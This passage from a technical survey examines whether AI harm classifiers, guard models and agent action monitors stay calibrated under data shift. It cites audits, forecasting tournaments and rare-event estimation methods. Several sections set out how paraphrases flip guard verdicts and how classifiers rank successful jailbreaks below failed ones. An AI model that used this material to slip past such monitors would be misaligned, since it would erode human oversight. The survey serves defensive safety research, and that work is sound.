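A model's confidence can fall appropriately on harder questions if it was trained on questions that were hard in the same way. The first RLCR model's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 62% to 44% when some of the necessary paragraphs were missing, but its ECE was still only 0.08, so its average confidence must have fallen too. During training, the model had seen thousands of questions with missing paragraphs.

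One possible cause of the problem is that reinforcement learning gives feedback only on the confidence values a model outputs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows mathematically that values a model rarely outputs get very little training signal. If a model almost never outputs 5%, training has few chances to reinforce that answer, even when it would earn a better reward. The paper proposes starting with a round of ordinary training whose target confidences are spread across the whole scale, so that reinforcement learning has more values to compare.

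An operator can also correct a model's average confidence after it starts a new task. Checking 50 answers on SimpleQA would estimate the 12% accuracy with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to show that an average confidence of 46% is too high. Lowering all the log-odds by the same amount would then correct the average without changing how the answers rank by confidence. This requires someone who knows the right answers and a task that lasts long enough to make the checking worthwhile.

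Some methods let the model decline to answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) combines a Brier penalty with a reward for abstaining when appropriate, and reports better calibration on the questions the model answered. That is useful for someone who reads only the answers, but it provides little information about the confidence the model would have stated on the questions it declined, which are probably the hardest.

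### New topics, new formats and new difficulty

A task can be new in its topic, format or difficulty, and most experiments change more than one of these at once. There is fairly good evidence that calibration transfers to new topics, as long as the model is about as accurate on them as it was in training. A model trained with RLCR on maths had an expected calibration error of 0.10 on both TriviaQA and GPQA. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, also trained on maths and improved calibration on the same two datasets. It treats SimpleQA as a more extreme shift that should be interpreted separately, and concludes that calibration on new datasets remains difficult.

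Models can stay calibrated through some changes of format. The HotpotQA-trained model had paragraphs to read with every training question and none with TriviaQA questions, yet its ECE on TriviaQA was only 0.06. But a new format can also lead a model to give wrong answers. One version of the maths-trained model first learned from 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis. On non-maths questions, it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised its accuracy on those datasets from 43.8% to 49.8%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.18 to 0.21, so its calibration did not improve.

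Calibration has not been shown to transfer to a new level of difficulty. It failed to transfer to SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA for both RLCR models, and the constant-50% comparison suggests that much of their improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from stating less extreme probabilities. This failure matters a great deal for a guardrail, because a predictor that gives roughly the same probabilities whether harm is common or rare will be wrong in at least one of the two situations.

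RLCR also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on calibration in other models. The MIT team repeated the HotpotQA experiment with OLMo-2-7B, where ECE on new datasets was 0.20 with RLCR and 0.48 with ordinary training. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.17 and 0.29. Tan and colleagues found that the same reward produced good calibration in a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems like those used in training. All of these models, including CALIBER's larger one with 30 billion parameters, are far smaller than the strongest ones in use, so the exact error rates may not apply to those.

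The written analysis also seems to help. When the MIT team told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on the new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the gain came from the reward.

### Stated confidence or internal signals?

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that because language models learn to state confidence from text, they learn how people express confidence rather than how often people are right when they do. Results from models not trained for calibration fit this argument. In *Confidence Before Answering*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 14% of maths questions correctly, and its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.77 implies that its average stated confidence was about 90%. The argument applies less well to RLCR, which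 trains a model's stated confidence on whether its answers were right.

Better information may exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity. A separate internal direction controlled the confidence they stated, and the two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal reduced calibration error substantially. The adjustment method worked across datasets, but that doesn't establish that the accuracy signal stays calibrated on a new task. In the MIT experiments, the probe was poorly calibrated on the new datasets, with an ECE of 0.38, up from 0.10 on HotpotQA.

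Token probabilities have had mixed results. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared them with a method based on whether a model's answers agree with one another, adjusting each method on one group of languages and testing it on another.

| Method | ECE in new languages | Brier score in new languages |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.14 | 0.17 |
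| Agreement-based method | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The agreement-based method also performed best when it was moved from one maths dataset to another, or from one question-answering dataset to another. A variant that combined agreement with token probabilities did well on familiar data but worse than plain token probabilities on new maths datasets, probably because the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. The method's usual statistical guarantee doesn't apply when the data shifts.

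No single source of confidence has been best on every dataset. RLCR's stated confidence beat the probe and the token probabilities on average, but the probe was better calibrated on MATH-500, and the token probabilities had an ECE of only 0.03 on CommonsenseQA. These differences are large enough that a developer should compare several sources on examples from the new task before relying on one.

### Forecasting events that haven't happened yet

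Forecasting questions come closer to harm prediction because they concern events outside the model that hadn't been decided when it was trained. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular tournament, FutureEval, for AI forecasting bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots had 90 minutes for each question and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

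For a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of −20 means that if the professionals gave the outcome that occurred a 70% chance, the bots gave it about 57%. The team of the ten best bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported −0.26 for the following season, equivalent to 69.8% against the professionals' 70%, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Individual bots are more uneven. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, and the four best individual forecasters were all human.

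ForecastBench, another comparison, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

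These scores combine calibration with discrimination, but they still limit how badly calibrated the best bots can be. If the professionals correctly gave 80% to a set of events and the bots, with the same information, gave 95%, the bots would score an average of 14 points per question below the professionals, far more than the observed gap. If the bots gave 85%, they would score only 0.9 points lower, which the tournament couldn't reliably detect. In spring, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots could therefore be somewhat overconfident, and they could be more overconfident than that if better information made up for it.

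Calibration has been measured directly for some smaller trained forecasters, such as those of Turtel and colleagues, but their calibration error was lowest on the kind of question they were trained on. Tournament results also reflect whole systems rather than a language model's first answer. ForecastBench lets entrants use search tools, extra training and combinations of models, any of which can improve calibration.

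Future events also often resemble past ones, so a forecaster predicting deliveries, petrol prices or elections can start from how often similar events happened before. The institute regards ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets as a better test of judgement about novel events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. It argues that forecasters can answer some of these questions from sports databases and climate records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It adds that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or combine existing market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells the work of its own superforecasters, but the objection matters for harm prediction because an agent's next command has no market price.

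The past has been a poor guide to AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. For example, he cites their estimate in summer 2026 of only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. One underestimate could be bad luck, but repeated ones suggest that forecasters relied too much on earlier years, when progress was slower.

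### Forecasts that depend on an action

A guardrail has to answer a conditional question, namely what will happen *if* the agent acts. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions about what will happen. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

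A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. If engineers run a "verify" command mainly before risky database moves, data loss may be more common after the command even though it prevents losses. The guardrail should instead use the causal probability P(H | do(a), c), which is the probability of harm H if action a were carried out in context c, whatever usually prompts it.

Alexander describes how the institute is studying this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play the game out many times to see how the results differ. This lets them measure the decision's true effect, which nobody can observe for a real election. Real forecasting is harder than a game, but the experiment could show how much accuracy a model loses when a question changes from ordinary to conditional, and from conditional to causal.

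### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

A model's confidence in its own answers could transfer better than its forecasts of outside events, because some signs of ignorance look the same on every subject. The MIT team asked who won a particular oceanography award in 2018. The RLCR model gave a wrong name with 25% confidence, noting that the person wasn't well known in the field. The ordinarily trained model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. A name that fits the question poorly is a warning sign in sport or law too. Many outside events give no such sign, so a model can't tell from its own activity that, for example, a company's backups stopped working last week.

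But a model's confidence in its answers can also transfer to new tasks less well than its estimates of harm, because it depends on the model's own skill, which differs from task to task and changes with further training. The chance that a deletion destroys needed data is the same whichever model predicts it, so developers can reuse a record of past deletions to train the next model. Labels marking which answers the old model got right become outdated when a new model gets different ones right. A model can also be wrong without any internal sign of doubt. If its training data repeated a false claim about a command, it may give the same wrong answer every time it is asked about that command.

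An agent's chance of completing a task depends on both its skill and its environment. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state this chance during simulated household tasks, and bases part of their reward on how well the stated chance matches the result. In three runs with PPO, a common training algorithm, noisy early updates made the agent's stated confidence collapse to a constant. Like forecaster B's single rating, a constant doesn't show which tasks the agent is about to fail.

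## Do today's harm classifiers stay calibrated on new data?

ProbGuard's low calibration error was for new prompts from the same datasets as its training prompts. Several groups have tested guard models on other datasets, which is a better guide to how they would perform in use. A guard model reads a request or a response and outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Researchers turn the word into a probability by comparing the scores z that the model gave to the two words before choosing one:

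P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Learning to predict the right word amounts to training on the log score, so these probabilities could well be calibrated on data like the training data, but they usually aren't calibrated on new data.

### The 2024 audit

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. When the models classified requests, their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the original Llama Guard. When they classified responses, it ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for a classifier from HarmBench, a project that collects harmful requests. Most models were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

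Each model's calibration also varied a lot between datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.09 and WildGuard had 0.34. On HarmBench's requests, Llama Guard had 0.68 and WildGuard had 0.06. A developer who compared them on only one of these datasets would have picked the worse-calibrated model for the other dataset.

A low ECE on HarmBench's requests can be misleading, because they are all harmful and a model that always answers "unsafe" with certainty gets a perfect score. For example, Liu and colleagues tried a correction that treats a model's output on a blank input as bias and removes it from every estimate. WildGuard rated a blank request 99.5% likely to be safe, so the correction multiplied its odds of "unsafe" by 199, which turns a 1% probability of "unsafe" into 67%. After the correction, WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.001 on HarmBench's requests but rose to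 0.587 on OpenAI's dataset.

Temperature scaling did less damage, but it barely improved calibration on requests. The researchers fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, a small dataset, and applied it to all the others. On the other six request datasets, average ECE changed by less than 0.01 for every model and rose for three of the six models. With XSTest included, the average fell for four. On responses, temperature scaling lowered ECE for eight of nine models, by up to 0.033. The exception was MD-Judge, the best calibrated, whose ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.145.

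Shift can also make a classifier underconfident. On jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past a model's refusals, WildGuard had an ECE of 0.349 but an F1 score of 0.928. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that are flagged, and a score that high requires at least 87% of verdicts to be right. Overconfidence can therefore explain at most 0.13 of the 0.349, and the rest must come from too little confidence in correct verdicts.

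This kind of ECE can also miss errors that affect a guardrail's decisions, because it groups cases by the model's confidence in its verdict, regardless of whether the verdict is "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose a guard model gives 1,000 "safe" and 1,000 "unsafe" verdicts, all with 95% confidence, and is right on 99% of the first group and 91% of the second. It is right 95% of the time overall, so the ECE is zero. But its confidence implies a 5% risk for the items it calls safe, when the true rate is 1%, and a guardrail that blocks anything above 2% risk would block all of them.

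### Newer guard models

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 guard models on seven datasets held out from the training of its own model, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows eight of the 13. The ranking measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher for models that rank unsafe items above safe ones. It excludes one dataset that contains only harmless requests.

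| Guard model | Ranking | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.877 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.718 | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.51 |
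| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

Llama Guard 4 looks average by ECE and Brier score, but its log score of 1.69 is far worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by always answering 50%. It must have made some mistakes with near-total confidence, which are the worst kind for a guardrail.

LLaDA-Guard works differently from the others. It hides a random 15% of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them if told that the text is safe, and again if told that it is unsafe. The difference gives a score s and a probability:

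s = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

P(unsafe | text) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The idea is that a model trained only to output a verdict can rely on a few suspicious words, whereas LLaDA-Guard has to account for the whole text. The second formula assumes that half of all texts are unsafe, as in LLaDA-Guard's training data. If only 1% are unsafe in deployment, an operator should subtract ln 99 (about 4.6) from every score. The estimated probability that a text with s = 3 is unsafe then falls from 95% to 17%.

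When Lek and colleagues had the same network output a verdict directly, its ranking and F1 score were worse on all five datasets in that comparison. They didn't compare the two methods' calibration, so the new method may not be the only reason for LLaDA-Guard's low ECE. The new method needs more computing, because its standard setting restores three samples of hidden words under each of the two labels.

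LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, but it was the best calibrated model on only one of the seven datasets. Its ECE ranged from 0.019 on XSTest's responses to 0.160 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Its ECE was 0.151 on the dataset of harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous.

The difference between LLaDA-Guard's ECE of 0.088 and WildGuard's 0.144 in the 2024 audit does not establish that calibration has improved, because the same model's ECE can vary between studies. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations, WildGuard's ECE was 0.198 in the audit and 0.080 in the 2026 comparison. Llama Guard 3's was 0.145 in the audit and 0.077 in the comparison. Differences in test setup can evidently change the result as much as a better model does.

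### When only the wording changes

A guard model's estimate should stay about the same when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard model rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 41% safe.

A language model paraphrased responses, and six guard models rated the paraphrases. Among responses that a guard model first rated at most 25% safe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Among those it first rated at least 75% safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. Some of these changes in rating may be justified, because the model that checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning made mistakes. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning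 by the paper's standard. This rose to 83% when it accepted only pairs it was at least 95% sure of.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to give all paraphrases of a response the same score, which requires no human labels. The average share of responses with a changed verdict fell by between 45% and 81%. The next table shows how this training affected the ECE of five of the models on BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled responses, with and without temperature scaling.

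| Guard model | Original | Original, scaled | After training | After training, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

Training improved calibration in the badly calibrated models but worsened it in the well calibrated ones. That is understandable, because a model can be consistent without being calibrated. If it rated every text 90% safe, it would be perfectly consistent even if many of them were harmful. The gains in consistency carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Among responses that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently rated safe, the share whose verdict changed rose from 6.5% before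 training to 10.0% after it.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that can go wrong when the data shifts: the classifier's ranking of requests, its probabilities and its threshold. The researchers trained a classifier to detect harmful requests using a language model's internal attention patterns, then tested it on reworded and translated requests and on WildJailbreak, a separate dataset. In the table, AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one.

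| Test requests | AUROC | ECE | F1, old threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Translated and back into English | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

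On WildJailbreak, the classifier still ranked 85% of pairs correctly, but its calibration error was eight times as large as on familiar requests. Choosing a new threshold with some labelled WildJailbreak requests recovered part of the lost F1. Under the most drastic changes to the text, AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Correcting the probabilities could not restore the ranking in that case.

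A correction that works on familiar data can also make calibration worse on new data. Luo and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on the original source, which cut the ECE there from 0.045 to 0.009. The same correction improved calibration on five of the shifted datasets, but it raised the ECE from 0.041 to 0.171 on requests translated back into English, partly because the classifier was less overconfident on those requests. Its log-odds needed to shrink by almost half on the original source but by only about a quarter on the translated requests, so the correction left it underconfident.

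### Estimating whether a guardrail is right

Privacy rules may prevent a company from reading the requests that its guardrail handles, so nobody can label them. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guardrail's verdict is right. It trained them on 12 of 13 safety and security datasets and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this until each dataset had served as the test.

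An 80% chance that a "safe" verdict is right means a 20% chance that the text is unsafe.

| Guardrail | Its accuracy | ECE if always trusted | Lowest ECE of any estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 0.307 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 0.321 | 0.216 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 0.417 | 0.223 |

Even the best estimator was wrong by about 20 percentage points on average, but its scores were more useful for ranking verdicts. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard, it scored the correct verdict higher in 78% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect verdict. Keeping only the verdicts that the best estimators rated most likely to be right could limit errors to 10% while retaining between 24% and 36% of verdicts, depending on the guardrail.

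But Faulkner and colleagues used the test labels to find the cut-off for a 10% error rate. An operator who can't read the requests wouldn't have those labels and, if the estimates were badly calibrated, wouldn't know where to set the cut-off. Faulkner and colleagues recommend choosing it from validated results and warn against treating the estimates as the guardrail's real accuracy. The operator would also have to check the remaining 64% to 76% of verdicts another way or do without them.

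### Better ranking, larger models and fresh labels

Like forecaster C, a model can rank texts well and still give the wrong probabilities. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked texts best of the 13 models that Lek and colleagues tested, but seven of the others were better calibrated, with a lower average ECE.

Larger models haven't been reliably better calibrated either. In the same comparison, ShieldGemma's ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.119 between its 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions, then rose to 0.161 at 27 billion. Qwen3Guard's ECE fell only from 0.166 to 0.138 between its 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. In Pinneri and Louizos's tests, the larger Granite Guardian was worse calibrated than the smaller one before any training.

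A much larger general-purpose model may be more accurate but give no usable probability. Faulkner and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples and asked it whether Granite Guardian's verdicts were right. It answered correctly 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the smaller models they had fine-tuned. However, the service they used returned only a yes-or-no answer, so they couldn't measure GPT-5.4's calibration.

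Labels from the new data help more, as long as the correction suits the error. In Pinneri and Louizos's tests, ShieldGemma's verdicts on BeaverTails were right only about 48% of the time, and its optimal temperature was 5, the highest they allowed. Temperature scaling never moves an estimate across 50%, so it can't change a wrong verdict. Lek and colleagues found that ShieldGemma ranked BeaverTails responses fairly well, so Platt scaling, which can move estimates across 50%, would probably work better.

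But labels are expensive, and checking ten groups of ratings to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 385 labelled cases per group, or nearly 4,000 for each new kind of data. If 1% of the texts are unsafe, a random sample of 4,000 contains about 40 unsafe ones, so the groups with high ratings may be nearly empty. The operator may also need to label a new sample if the users or the guarded model change. In the 2024 audit, for example, one HarmBench classifier had an ECE of 0.03 on jailbreak responses from the model Qwen and 0.30 on those from Solar.

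### From unsafe text to harm

Nearly all these studies measure agreement with labels on text, so a well-calibrated guard model predicts how an annotator would label the text, not whether harm will occur.

A guard model's label for a response may partly reflect the request. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe response with a safe request and then with an unsafe one, and asked each guard model to judge only the response. The unsafe request raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The verdicts of NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging responses, barely changed.

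To measure how often harmful requests lead to harmful responses, Luo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on 100 harmful requests and a jailbreak version of each. It gave a harmful response to 5 of the plain requests and 27 of the jailbreaks. Their classifier for harmful requests was worse at recognising the jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.803 compared with 0.936 for the plain requests. It also tended to give the 27 jailbreaks that succeeded lower scores than the 73 that failed. Its AUROC for predicting success was 0.220, which means that when a successful jailbreak was paired with a failed one, the classifier scored the failed one higher 78% of the time.

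This matters for a filter that can block only a small share of harmless requests. At a threshold that blocked 5.7% of them, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 jailbreaks that would have failed, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. That still reduced the number of harmful responses from 27 to 23, but 35% of the jailbreaks that got through succeeded, compared with 27% of all the jailbreaks.

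The same 100 jailbreaks succeeded 27% of the time against Llama, 70% against Mistral and 10% against Qwen. All 100 requests were harmful, so a perfect detector of harmful intent would assign each a 100% probability of harmful intent, whichever model received it. Predicting whether a response will be harmful requires information about which model will answer.

Training on whether the jailbreak succeeded can help. Luo and colleagues did this with the same kind of internal signals and reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the jailbreaks and 0.725 on WildJailbreak. The reversed ranking is also less general than the Llama result suggests, because Mistral's version of the classifier performed close to chance. The number of successful jailbreaks depends on the judge. Llama Guard labeled 27 of Llama's responses harmful, but a judge based on Qwen3 labeled only 14 of those 27 harmful.

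A harmful response causes damage only if somebody uses it, it works, and it gives them something they couldn't easily have found elsewhere. None of the five studies recorded any of this. An agent's actions can be even harder to judge from text alone. "Delete the old project folder" contains nothing that an annotator would flag, but whether it destroys needed data depends on the company's backups.

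### Scoring an agent's actions

There seem to be very few published tests of whether harm probabilities for an agent's actions stay calibrated on unfamiliar tools. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes calibrated confidence as hard to obtain when models use tools. It adds that researchers rarely check whether the scores agents use to choose between plans are calibrated.

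Some work on agents grades risk without giving a probability. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) uses a scale from 3, for almost no chance of a risky outcome, to 0, for a likely severe one. A "likely mild" and a "possible severe" outcome both get a 1. The scale is convenient for comparing agents, but a guardrail can't recover the probability from a score that combines likelihood and severity.

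*CASEL* (2026) comes closer to what a guardrail needs. It estimates the probability that each proposed tool call will fail, corrects that estimate with isotonic or temperature scaling on separate data, and considers cost when choosing among six responses. But failure is different from harm. A deletion command can run as intended and destroy the only copy of a file, and a failed command may do no damage.

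Harm can also build up over several steps, so *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) calibrates a risk score for the agent's whole run. It uses weighted conformal prediction and raises an alarm when the data drift. Its experiments include a working loop of retrieval and tool use, but leave production traffic and human labels from real deployments for future work.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest calibration figure for an action monitor. Before an agent runs any tools, NEXUS checks the agent's plan against nine fixed rules and looks for passwords and other sensitive data. It also calculates a risk score from nine features, such as the plan's length and whether any step is irreversible. NEXUS mainly uses this score when a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, to decide whether to block the plan or ask the user.

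After Platt scaling, the risk score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.013 on 128 artificial plans built from the same templates as the training plans. With so few plans, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about that size by chance. The labels also came from the templates, and nobody ran the plans to see whether they did damage.

On outside benchmarks, Hossain and colleagues scored the whole system's verdicts, not the calibration of its risk score. F1 was 0.949 on the artificial plans and 0.861 on R-Judge, a public collection of agent records with safety labels. In a separate comparison, retraining the risk score on R-Judge's own labels also helped, raising F1 from 0.848 to 0.892.

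On AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that often use the same tools, F1 fell to 0.591. Half of the tasks were harmful, and so were 51% of those that NEXUS flagged, hardly better than flagging at random. NEXUS was given only the tools each task would use, not the user's request, so it often couldn't tell a harmful task from its harmless counterpart. Recalibrating the risk score wouldn't fix this. At best, it would give both tasks in such a pair a 50% probability of harm.

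## Can the estimates be trusted for rare harms and for actions an agent has selected?

A harm predictor can have a low average calibration error and still cause a guardrail to make bad decisions. It may underestimate the probability of harms so rare that tests contain almost no examples of them. Its estimates may also be right on average for a group of actions but too low for the ones the agent proposes, if the agent proposes only the most harmful actions in the group.

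### How many harmless trials are enough?

Suppose an operator runs a command in n independent trials and sees no harm. If each run has a risk p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 95% confidence level, the largest risk still compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A thousand harmless runs rule out only risks above about 0.3%, and ruling out a risk above one in a million takes about three million harmless runs. If one run causes harm, it takes about 4.7 million runs.

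*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that two thousand trials of a model typically show no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 failures in a million uses.

More trials don't help if the labels are too unreliable. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions. A judge model flagged at least one answer from Llama 3.1 8B for 74% of the questions, but flagged the model's single most likely answer for only 1.6%. Some of the difference could come from the judge's errors. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the questions even if every answer was harmless. People can check rare flags by hand, and until they do, a measured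 rate close to the judge's error rate is weak evidence of harm.

### A tenfold error that hardly shows

If a predictor rates every action's risk of harm at 0.1% when the true risk is 1%, harm is ten times as common as predicted. Yet on most measures of accuracy, the predictor scores barely worse than if it had predicted 1%.

| Score | Correct rating of 1% | Rating of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.009 |
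| Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00998 |
| Log score | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) rises by less than one percentage point, and by even less if the test also includes accurately rated actions. The Brier score rises by 0.8% and the log score by 25%.

An operator can find the error by looking only at the low-rated actions and calculating the ratio of actual to expected harms. If 1,000 actions are rated 0.1% but their true risk is 1%, the expected number of harms is one, but about ten would occur. If the 0.1% rating were correct, five or more harms would occur only 0.4% of the time. The same test takes about a million actions if the predictor rates a risk of one in 100,000 at one in a million.

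The log score also penalizes overestimates of small risks more heavily than underestimates, which is the opposite of what a guardrail needs. If the true risk is 0.1%, reporting 1% worsens the expected score by 0.0067, while reporting 0.01% worsens it by only 0.0014. The tenfold overestimate is therefore penalized almost five times as heavily as the tenfold underestimate. Under the Brier score, it is penalized 100 times as heavily.

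Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a score that depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A tenfold underestimate receives a penalty of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4, however rare the event is. Estimates of zero are common for rare events, and they make the score infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids this with a family of proper scores that weight each threshold t by (t + ε)^(−α). The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. Underestimates receive the larger penalty when α is above about 1.5. Both kinds of score require the true probability, so they suit benchmarks where researchers have already measured it by brute force.

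### Making rare failures common enough to count

People can search for inputs that make a model fail, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't reveal how probable failure is on ordinary inputs. *Importance sampling* keeps the probability. Researchers sample from an altered process in which the failure is common, then weight each sample x by how likely it was originally:

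P(failure) = average of [P_original(x) / P_altered(x)] × failure(x)

where failure(x) is 1 or 0. Suppose a model produces a dangerous command once in a million answers, and an altered version produces it once in ten. A thousand samples from the altered version contain about 100 such commands. If each has a weight of 1/100,000, the average is one in a million, as it should be.

Wu and Hilton tested this on small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model outputting a particular token when given random input of a certain type, such as Python code. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best, followed by *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability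 distribution to the model's internal activity and extends it to values not yet seen. Both methods did better than plain sampling.

On the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events because none of the inputs it sampled triggered them. The best of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which approaches the event through a series of less rare ones, was less biased but more erratic. Their method usually did best when underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, while the extrapolation method did best when underestimates were penalized much more.

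Later methods handle whole answers instead of single tokens. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, and matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered the model's weights instead. In their simplest tests, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the training of the altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered and concentrates sampling on half-written answers that look likely to lead to the rare event.

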